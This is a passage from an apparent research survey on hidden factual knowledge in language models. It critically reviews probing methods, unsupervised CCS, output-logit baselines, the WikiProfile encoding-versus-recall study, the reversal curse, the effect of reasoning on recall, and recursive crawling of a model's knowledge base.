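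*Inside-Out* says a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal method beats every possible external one. The experiment compared three untrained external methods with a probe trained on 2,000 labelled examples of the same four relations. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on the same examples but given only the output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues report no such comparison, so the 40% gap may partly reflect the probe's training on labelled data.

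They removed the test questions from the training set. But a few big record labels and manufacturers are the answer to many questions, so the probe could still learn to favour common answers, as the optimised prompts for BERT did. This is much less likely for questions about spouses, because the same person is rarely the answer to more than one, and the gap appeared for those questions too.

A probe may also have enough capacity to learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can get them right only by memorising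 them. A probe's selectivity is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network did about as well on the real task (97.3%) but got 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

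Gekhman and colleagues report no control task, though memorisation is less of a worry with their linear probe. A control task for their study could randomly mark each manufacturer and record label "correct" or "incorrect", then test how well the probe predicts those marks when the same answers recur in new questions.

The training examples could teach a probe to prefer neat, database-style names. To save work, Gekhman and colleagues kept only greedy answers that exactly matched the database, so every correct example used the database's wording. The wrong examples came from sampling at temperature 2, which tends to give odder text. Such a preference would matter most for the 7% of questions the model never answered correctly, because the correct candidate came from the database and all the other candidates came from the model. Gekhman and colleagues report no check for this. A simple one would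 be to add false answers from the same database, such as the names of other manufacturers, and see whether the probe ranks them highly too.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that a probe fit only on cases where the model answers truthfully may track either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to say. The correct examples in *Inside-Out* were all greedy answers, so its probe's training data had the same ambiguity. But the probe can't simply have learned to predict the model's output, because it often ranked first an answer that the model almost never gives.

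Two later studies used stronger controls. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time. Their probe had an AUC of 0.96 on types of argument that it hadn't seen in training. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. It resembles $K$, but it usually pools all the questions, while $K$ compares answers within one question.

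But most of this information was also in the output. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit. The difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO" had an AUC of 0.89 without any training. The model had a strong bias towards "YES". Correcting for this by moving the cut-off between the two answers, with the new position chosen using other types of argument, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe added almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.989 compared with 0.980 for the logit difference.

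Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This is a serious problem for studies that compare a probe with the answer the model gives. It applies less directly to *Inside-Out*, which already includes P(True), a score computed from the output logits. *Inside-Out* also depends only on how the candidates are ranked, so a badly placed cut-off can't have caused the gap it reports. And it asks the model to recall facts, whereas Villuri and colleagues' test supplies the premises. Another of their results is more worrying for *Inside-Out*. In the usual setting, where a model writes answers and a probe grades them, a classifier that saw only ten features of the answer text did at least as well as the probes.

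Another control is to train the probe on a different model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Probes trained on a similar-sized model's activations generally did about as well as probes trained on the model's own. Much of what these probes detect must therefore be how hard a question is for models in general.

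However, the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, which could hide a signal specific to one model. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that activations carry some information about a model's own memory, but that it contributes little. Nobody has applied the same control to the candidate answers in *Inside-Out*. The consistent results there still make it likely that activations help rank answers in ways the three output scores miss, but the 40% also includes whatever the probe learned from the labels.

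### Recall and truth

A probe might also detect that the model is using a learned association, whether or not the resulting answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by dividing wrong answers into two kinds. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association between Obama and Chicago. A model that wrongly says an obscure person was born in Portland may have no such association to draw on.

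To separate these cases, they blocked the path by which information about the subject reaches the point where the model writes its answer, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Of 12,293 completions by Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

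Probes distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. For associated errors, the AUC fell to between 0.58 and 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave an AUC of 0.49 for associated errors, no better than guessing. Associated errors made up 14% of completions about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something.

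*Inside-Out* is partly protected against this because all the candidate answers to a question share the same subject, so a general signal that the model recognises the Volvo B58 can't favour one manufacturer over another. But a signal that an answer is associated with the subject could still raise $K$ by ranking "Volvo" above "Stellantis". It would help less against "BMW", which is also strongly linked to "B58". $K^*$ is the better measure here because it requires the correct answers to rank above the tempting wrong ones as well.

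Other work suggests that reading a model's activations helps most when the model is confidently wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds that a probe adds little on datasets where a model's confident answers are right 74% to 83% of the time. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), P(True) had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three standard question sets, about the same as a method that reads the activations. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, P(True) had an AUC of only 0.48, while the activation-based method reached 0.93.

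That is hard to reconcile with the weak results on associated errors, since both involve wrong answers that a model is likely to give. The training data may also include many corrections of popular misconceptions, so that models learn the true answer as well as the false one. Or the internal method may learn from labelled examples how misconceptions are typically worded.

It also helps to know whether a model ever saw the fact. *LUMOS* uses a model family whose training text is public. On rare facts from that text, it reports a score of 84% for probes and 54% for the models' own answers. These scores are for different tasks, so their difference is not a count of hidden facts. The probes scored 71% to 83% on material the models had seen and 51% to 64% on events after the training data ended, as one would expect if the probes read stored facts. The drop may be exaggerated, because the main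 test kept only later events that every model had failed to answer in earlier tries.

### Probing without labels

All these probes need someone to label the training answers, so they don't solve the 2021 problem of questions that nobody can label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

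It takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". The model reads both. The method then rescales the activations so that the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average and spread, because otherwise the final word would be the easiest thing to detect. Finally, it looks for a linear probe $p$ that gives each text a probability of being true and makes the following loss as small as possible over all the questions:

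$$\left[p(x^+) - \left(1 - p(x^-)\right)\right]^2 + \min\left\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right\}^2.$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. Reversing all of a probe's answers doesn't change its loss. Burns and colleagues assume that one can tell which of the two directions means "true", and in the tests they choose the one that gives more correct answers.

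Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise this loss without detecting truth. Take any feature $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is zero. A probe for even numbers of letters therefore has the same loss as a perfect probe for truth. They also proved that, with a corrected version of the loss, one can change any probe to give any other set of answers without changing its loss.

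The proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the feature, or training may never find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They had it classify film reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompts, but its accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added, and many of the probes perfectly distinguished prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

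They then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. In a subtler version, they wrote in the prompt that Alice dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values, but almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while getting most other topics right. Two simpler label-free methods, which group the activations without using the consistency rule, stayed accurate in this version, though they had also failed in the tests with random words and Alice's stated opinions.

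Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answer was still present in the activations. CCS found the most prominent feature, which its loss does not require to be the truth. The consistency rule may contribute little, since CCS and one of the simpler methods agreed with each other more often than their accuracies would predict. The results with Alice resemble the human simulator from the 2021 report, which outputs what a person would conclude. Farquhar and colleagues point out a more mundane explanation, that the probe may only detect whether Alice's word matches the final word of the prompt.

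They expect later label-free methods to have similar trouble, because representing what many different people believe should help a model predict human writing, and those beliefs can be consistent too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to keep CCS from picking up other prominent features. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* still reports AUCs of 0.54 to 0.85 for CCS, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 for probes trained with labels.

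### Looking again at the output probabilities

Some of the gap between what a model knows and what it outputs may be visible without a probe. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at the most likely tokens at the start of a model's answer. A model may answer that the capital of Washington state is Seattle while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their Hits@k score is the share of questions for which the correct answer is among the $k$ most likely tokens.

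For Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Tao and colleagues report 17.2% for the single most likely token and 57.9% for the top five. Their appendix gives top-five figures of 48.3% for the most common subjects, 42.4% for a middle group and 36.9% for the rarest, all too low to average 57.9%.

The matching rule is a bigger problem. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. If the answer is "University of Leeds", the token "University" counts, though it fits every other university too. Each extra token adds another chance of an accidental match, and no baseline measures how often this happens. With the top 100 tokens, Llama-3-8B scores 90.5% on the most common subjects and 87.1% on the rarest. If the scores reflected real knowledge, they should drop more steeply. Grading the tokens against the answers to other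 questions, as with repeated tries, would show how many matches are accidental.

Tao and colleagues also ran a more convincing test that required complete answers. Their prompt told models to say "unsure" if they didn't know, which may have held back some correct answers. To recover these, they removed "unsure" and other uninformative tokens, took the most likely remaining token, and let the model continue from there. On the most common DBpedia subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B, from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B, and from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral-7B. So some models did hold back correct answers, but for Llama-3-8B the gain is far smaller than Hits@k suggests. Some of the new answers may also be lucky guesses, since accuracy doesn't penalize replacing "unsure" with a wrong answer.

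Strict grading can also create an apparent gap. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gives "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch in New York. The database lists "Tuckahoe marble", so an exact comparison marks the answer wrong. Their method lets the model choose only tokens that continue a name on a fixed list, without changing the weights or the question.

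The first test set has 19,137 questions, many with several correct answers. Answers are scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. The constraint raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 32.3% to 46.0%. With the constraint, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.0%, slightly more than the large model without it. On a second set of more specialised questions, the large model's score rose from 8.7% to 32.0%.

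El Hamdani and colleagues attribute much of the gain to answers that were already right but in the wrong form. *Inside-Out* offers some support, because exact matching there found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the relation. (Strict grading can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out* itself, since a judge model accepted other wordings.) But the list also helps because it contains every answer the database has for the relation. A question about materials comes with a list of materials, so the model can't give an answer of the wrong type or one that the database lacks. That makes the task closer to recognition than to recall. Grading the unconstrained answers with a lenient judge would show how much of the gain comes from wording. Running the constrained method with the subject removed from each question would show how many points the model can get from the list without using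 any knowledge of the subject.

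## Stored facts that a model fails to recall, and what reasoning recovers

A list of possible answers can help a model because recognising an answer is often easier than recalling it. A model that fails a plain question may also produce the fact when it reads the text in which the fact originally appeared. Calderon and colleagues use this difference to separate facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't reach. They conclude that the strongest models in their study had stored nearly everything they were asked about, and that most of the remaining errors were failures of recall.

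### One fact, ten questions

Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the source text. The answer to a direct question is the object, and the answer to a reverse question is the subject. In their example, the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model may name the club when given the band, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

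Two of the ten questions test encoding (whether the model has stored the fact) by showing the model the source passage up to the object. Another four test knowledge without the passage, using two wordings in each direction, one close to Wikipedia's and the other more natural. The last four test recognition with multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions.

A model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either encoding question, and as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions.

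Calderon and colleagues measure knowledge both with and without reasoning before the answer. They measure encoding only without it, so that a model can't work the answer out. Every fact then gets one of five knowledge profiles, which would look like this for Oasis:

- **Encoding failure:** the model can't produce the club's name from the passage, and it fails the knowledge questions with or without reasoning.
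- **Recall failure:** it produces the name from the passage but fails at least one knowledge question even with reasoning.
- **Direct recall:** it produces the name from the passage and passes all four knowledge questions without reasoning.
- **Recall with reasoning:** it produces the name from the passage but passes all four knowledge questions only with reasoning.
- **Inference without encoding:** it fails on the passage but passes all four knowledge questions with reasoning, perhaps by working out which Manchester club a new local band would have played.

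### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI with and without reasoning and took eight responses per task, about 4.5 million in all. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded them. On a sample of 4,160 responses, a grader built on GPT-5 agreed with it 98.2% of the time. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with reasoning | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
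|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Reasoning cut these failures to 11% and 12%.

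Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model bigger improves what it stores more than what it can recall. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall a fact it has encoded, and the smallest model had encoded very few. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 90% to 41%, so the largest model was also much better at recall.

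### What the definitions do to the numbers

Passing one question out of two is easier than passing four out of four, so a gap between encoding and knowledge would appear even if all six questions were equally hard. Suppose that a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each one. The shares of facts that count as encoded and as known are then

$$1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

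A third of the facts would look stored but hard to recall, although the passage hadn't helped the model at all.

In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, which narrows the gap. If all six results always agreed, there would be no gap. But the counting rule alone could produce gaps as large as those in the study. If GPT-5's encoding rate of 95% came from two independent questions, it would have a 78% chance of passing each one and a 38% chance of passing all four of a set of such questions. It actually knew 62% of the facts without reasoning, so the gap between 95% and 62% is weak evidence that recall is the main problem. A fairer comparison would be between success on the direct question with the passage and without it.

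The all-four rule also treats a model that fails one question the same as a model that fails all four. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it had encoded, and at least one reverse question for 26%. It failed in at least one direction for about 35%, and in both for only about 8%. When it failed in only one direction, it passed both questions in the other, so it could recall the fact when simply asked.

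Calderon and colleagues tested five other thresholds to see whether their results depended on the choice of 0.5. Even at 0.99, the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts, and there were still more than 10% that they knew only with reasoning. The encoding results therefore probably don't come from narrow majorities of correct answers. But every check still counted a fact as encoded if the model passed either encoding question, and as known only if it passed all four knowledge questions.

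### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The source passages have a median length of 100 words, so the text around a blank can hint at the answer. Calderon and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro reject blanks that a reader could fill without knowing the fact. Their instructions rule out "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___" because a reader can guess South Africa without having heard of the airline. Of 33,709 candidate blanks, 12,031 passed the checks for guessable or ambiguous answers. Later steps removed more facts, including 43 that the researchers rejected by hand.

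Many of the remaining answers look hard to guess. One passage describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three founding members, and stops before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. Other cases are less clear. Under the instructions, a blank for "first modern Olympics" is acceptable in a passage about an ancient stadium in Athens that reopened after refurbishment and hosted opening and closing ceremonies. A well-informed reader could probably fill in that blank.

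Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can seldom guess the answer from the passage. A stronger model may be better at guessing as well as at remembering. Researchers could test this by replacing the names in the passage with invented ones, much as Cao and colleagues blanked out the subjects of their questions. If a model still gave the right answer, it could have done so without having stored the fact.

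### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages, using page views as a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in training text. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare and 84.6% of the popular. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models often store rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

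The counting rule complicates this result too. If the two encoding questions were independent, Gemini-3-Pro's encoding rates would imply a 77% chance of passing each question about a rare fact and 93% for a popular one. At those rates, it would pass all four knowledge questions 34% of the time for rare facts and about 75% for popular ones. That gap is roughly twice the actual gap. The small difference in encoding may therefore understate how much more firmly the model stored the popular facts.

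The high encoding rates may also not hold for other sources, since developers probably emphasize Wikipedia in training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* takes its 1,094 questions from web documents that models are less likely to have seen, and each question has two conflicting but documented answers. The best of 32 models gave both answers for 52.4% of the questions and only one for nearly all the rest. Reasoning improved the scores but didn't close the gap. Models gave both answers more often when the less common one appeared more often in the corpus. These scores alone can't show whether a model never stored the missing answer or stored it but left it out.

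### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues named the trouble with reverse questions the reversal curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, illustrate it with a model that learns that Alice's husband is Bob and then can't answer who Bob's wife is. The cause seems to be that training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice" but doesn't directly make "Alice" more likely after "Bob". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 as training continues, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above that of a random guess.

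In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models recalled fewer encoded facts in the reverse direction than in the direct one. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the direct direction and 74% in reverse. This comparison is fairer than the one between encoding and knowledge because a model has to pass both wordings in either direction. But on multiple-choice versions, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

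A model can answer a multiple-choice question with only the link from band to club, though. If Oasis is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches the club in the question.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models store the two directions of a fact separately. They compared training methods for reducing the reversal curse, and these worked only if the training explicitly made the model predict the subject as well as the object. The models' activations also looked more like separate entries for the two directions than a single record of the fact. Some reverse failures may therefore be gaps in what the model learned. Ma and colleagues raised a small model's success on reverse questions from near zero to 50% by changing its training data, which fits this view. GPT-5's gap is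 only nine points, possibly because its training text states many facts in both orders.

### Recognition and smaller hints

Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that models can choose correctly by matching the options to the question. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Knowing Without Naming*. They asked six open models to name the word that fits each dictionary definition, 21 times per word. Depending on the model, 15% to 29% of the English words never came up, but the models could still pick out most of these words from four options. When the researchers replaced the right word with a wrong one that roughly fitted the definition, the models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time across English and Chinese, so some correct choices must come from matching. The models chose the right word 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the replacement, so matching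 probably doesn't explain all of their success.

Xia and colleagues then tried a smaller hint, the word's first letter. Another 20 attempts without a hint recovered 11.2% of the missing English words, and 20 attempts with the correct first letter recovered 61.6%. A wrong letter lowered the figure to 4.8%. The attempts without a hint serve as a baseline, because some words that fail 21 times will eventually come up by chance. The first letter also narrows the search, and Xia and colleagues could not rule out that the models simply looked for a word that fitted both the letter and the definition. In the same test on 300 items other than word definitions, some of them arithmetic, the hint recovered only 2%.

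In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) had more success with trivia questions by starting each response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. Across 16 models, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris, and a token often reveals more than a letter because it can be a whole word.

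To measure the effect of guessing, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token of an answer with a wrong one. The wrong token began an answer of the same type, and the model had assigned it about the same probability. Four models continued the correct start with more confidence on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that the models had stored something about many of the answers, but the preference is modest.

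Reasoning without any hint can also fix many of the errors that the first token fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, at least one of 16 reasoning samples was correct on 77% of those errors, compared with 59% of all its errors.

### Why reasoning helps with one-step facts

Reasoning helped models recall facts even when the question took only one step, such as naming the club where Oasis first played. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but did not recall without it, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where recall without reasoning was weakest. Reasoning raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from nine points to two. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

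One possible explanation is luck, because reasoning can make answers more varied and so give a model more chances to hit the right one. Calderon and colleagues tested this by measuring how consistent the answers were. Greater variety could explain a model going from zero correct responses out of eight to two, but it is a poor explanation for going from zero to seven. In six models trained to reason, reasoning increased both the share of questions with at least one correct response and the share with nearly all responses correct. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, which were prompted to reason but not trained to, correct answers appeared more often but less consistently, so luck is a more plausible explanation for their gains.

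A model could also answer consistently by inference. It might reason that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there, and that the club often hosted new bands. It could then answer "the Boardwalk" every time without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely because reasoning helped much less with facts that the models had not encoded. But Gemini-3-Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts and GPT-5 about 100. The models probably also knew less about the topics surrounding those facts, which would make inference harder too.

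The recovery rate of 40% to 65% may be somewhat too high. It covers facts for which the model failed at least one question in a first round of eight responses, and some of those failures were probably narrow. A second round without reasoning would recover a few of these facts by chance, as repeated attempts did for Xia and colleagues. Running it would show how many of the recovered facts needed reasoning.

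### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps. They tested three models with reasoning that can be switched on or off, and drew up to 100 samples for each of 2,000 questions. Half the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and half used the same four relations as *Inside-Out*. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The few questions labelled as complex did not clearly benefit more than the simple ones, which suggests that breaking a question into steps is not the main way reasoning helps.

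With 100 tries, some correct answers could again be luck. One of the paper's examples asks for the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered 2019. With reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018. A model that knew only the approximate date would probably hit the right year at some point in 100 tries. Each try with reasoning also uses many more tokens, so comparing the two modes at the same number of tries gives reasoning a much larger token budget.

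To isolate the effect of extra computation, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On a single try, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. The network does calculations for every token it reads, and later tokens can use the results even if the text is meaningless. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so switching to reasoning mode doesn't explain the whole gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

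Gekhman and colleagues next tested whether related facts in the reasoning help the model recall the answer, an effect they call factual priming. They used another model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning, then removed facts already in the question and any statement that gave either the correct answer or the model's own answer as the solution. With reasoning switched off, the model did considerably better when the prompt included the remaining facts than when it included filler of the same length. On the four-relation set, replacing the reasoning with these facts while leaving reasoning mode on worked as well as the full reasoning.

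In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Flash for the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it named the wrong person. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings. The researchers removed the line that identified the tenth and put the rest of the list in the prompt, and the model correctly answered Birendra. With filler text instead, it named the seventh king. The list may have helped the model recall the name, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers. Either way, the information in the list came from the model's own weights, unlike a hint from an experimenter.

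A list that passed the filter could still contain the correct answer if no statement connected it to the question, so the model might only have had to recognise it. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also tried removing every fact that mentioned the answer. This reduced the gain, but the remaining facts still helped much more than filler.

Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to related facts, but their single-try results suggest a larger role for extra computation. Full reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on the other set, only slightly above the 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. The comparison is rough because the full-reasoning figures leave out 25 questions from one set and 39 from the other. Related facts may matter more over many tries, which are the focus of their comparison.

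In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of related facts. They trained one model to add missing facts to a short list of retrieved ones, then gave the longer list to a second model whose weights stayed fixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. The improvement must come from the added facts, since nothing else changed for the second model. But those facts may have supplied a missing step or even the answer, so this is weaker evidence that related facts help a model recall something it has stored.

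Models may not make full use of reasoning to recall facts by default. Ma and Hewitt found that an explicit instruction to think step by step improved factual recall in models already trained to reason, although such models don't need it for mathematics. Further training on factual questions also improved their recall.

### When the reasoning contains invented facts

The model generates the related facts itself, so some may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of Gemini-2.5-Flash with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the four-relation set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

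Hard questions could explain much of this difference, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared samples for the same question, plotting accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for the other set. They take a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts reduce accuracy. However, random variation in the accuracy without false facts would also flatten the line, so the average difference within each question would be a clearer measure. Even that would not prove that a false fact caused a wrong answer, since a poor start to a sample might lead to both.

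Gekhman and colleagues also estimated that keeping only samples whose reasoning contains facts, none of them false, would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. The web search that identifies the false facts adds outside information, so not all of this gain comes from parametric knowledge. Keeping every sample whose reasoning contains any facts, true or false, requires no search and would raise accuracy to 30.2% and 58.4%.

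## Building a knowledge base from one starting entity

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the facts in advance, so they couldn't discover knowledge they hadn't thought to ask about. A recursive crawl takes its questions from the model's own answers. A program gives the model one entity, such as a person or a city, and asks for everything the model knows about it. The program then asks about each new entity in the answer, and repeats this with each answer it gets. It stores the results in a knowledge base, a database of short statements that people can search and count. Each statement, such as (Canberra, capital of, Australia), has a subject, a predicate and an object.

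### From two rounds to ten

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) describes an early crawler of this kind, built around GPT-3. For each entity, the crawler first prompted GPT-3 for the relations that applied to it, such as place of birth or employer, and then for the objects of each relation separately. It repeated the prompts with other names for the entity and other wordings of the relation, and kept an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it.

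Cohen and colleagues also showed GPT-3 that it could decline to answer. Five of the ten solved examples in the prompt had the answer "Don't know", and these came from questions that GPT-3 had got wrong. In crawls from 100 test entities, 83.3% of the statements were correct after one round and 82.0% after two. Without the "Don't know" examples and the rewordings, the figures were 54.6% and 43.4%. Mistakes can spread in a crawl because a wrong object in one round becomes a subject in the next, which is partly why Cohen and colleagues stopped after two rounds.

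Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, went ten layers deep and called the result GPTKB. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined a system of linked documents in 1945. Asking about every relation separately would have taken too many calls, so they sent one prompt per entity. The procedure has four steps:

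1. The program asks the model for all the facts it knows about an entity. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more statements for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
2. The same model sorts the objects into named entities, such as people and organisations, and everything else, such as dates and phrases.
3. Each new named entity joins a queue. The program finishes one layer of the queue before it starts the next, which is known as breadth-first search.
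4. After the crawl, other programs merge duplicate predicates, classes and entities.

Suppose the seed is the architect Walter Burley Griffin. In the first round, the model generates three statements: he designed Canberra, his wife was Marion Mahony Griffin, and he was born in 1876. The program sets 1876 aside as a date and adds Canberra and Marion Mahony Griffin to the queue. In the second round, the model's statements about Canberra are that it is the capital of Australia and that "Burley Griffin" planned it. Its statements about Marion Mahony Griffin are that she worked for Frank Lloyd Wright and that she designed the Mahony Pavilion in Melbourne, a building that doesn't exist.

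The third round will therefore include questions about Burley Griffin and the Mahony Pavilion. The program will treat "Burley Griffin" as a new name and collect the architect's facts a second time. The model may also supply an owner and a builder for the pavilion, and the program will ask about them too.

The last step catches only some of these duplicates. GPTKB started with 788,000 predicates, including variants such as "isA" and "instanceOf". The program compared each predicate with the more common ones, using vectors that represent the meaning of their names, and merged it into the closest if the two were similar enough. This left 567,000. The same method cut the number of classes (types such as "city" or "film") from 103,000 to 4,715. The program looked for duplicate entities only among people, and merged two entries if they had the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their statements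 in common. The river Elbe still has five entries, three of which give its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km.

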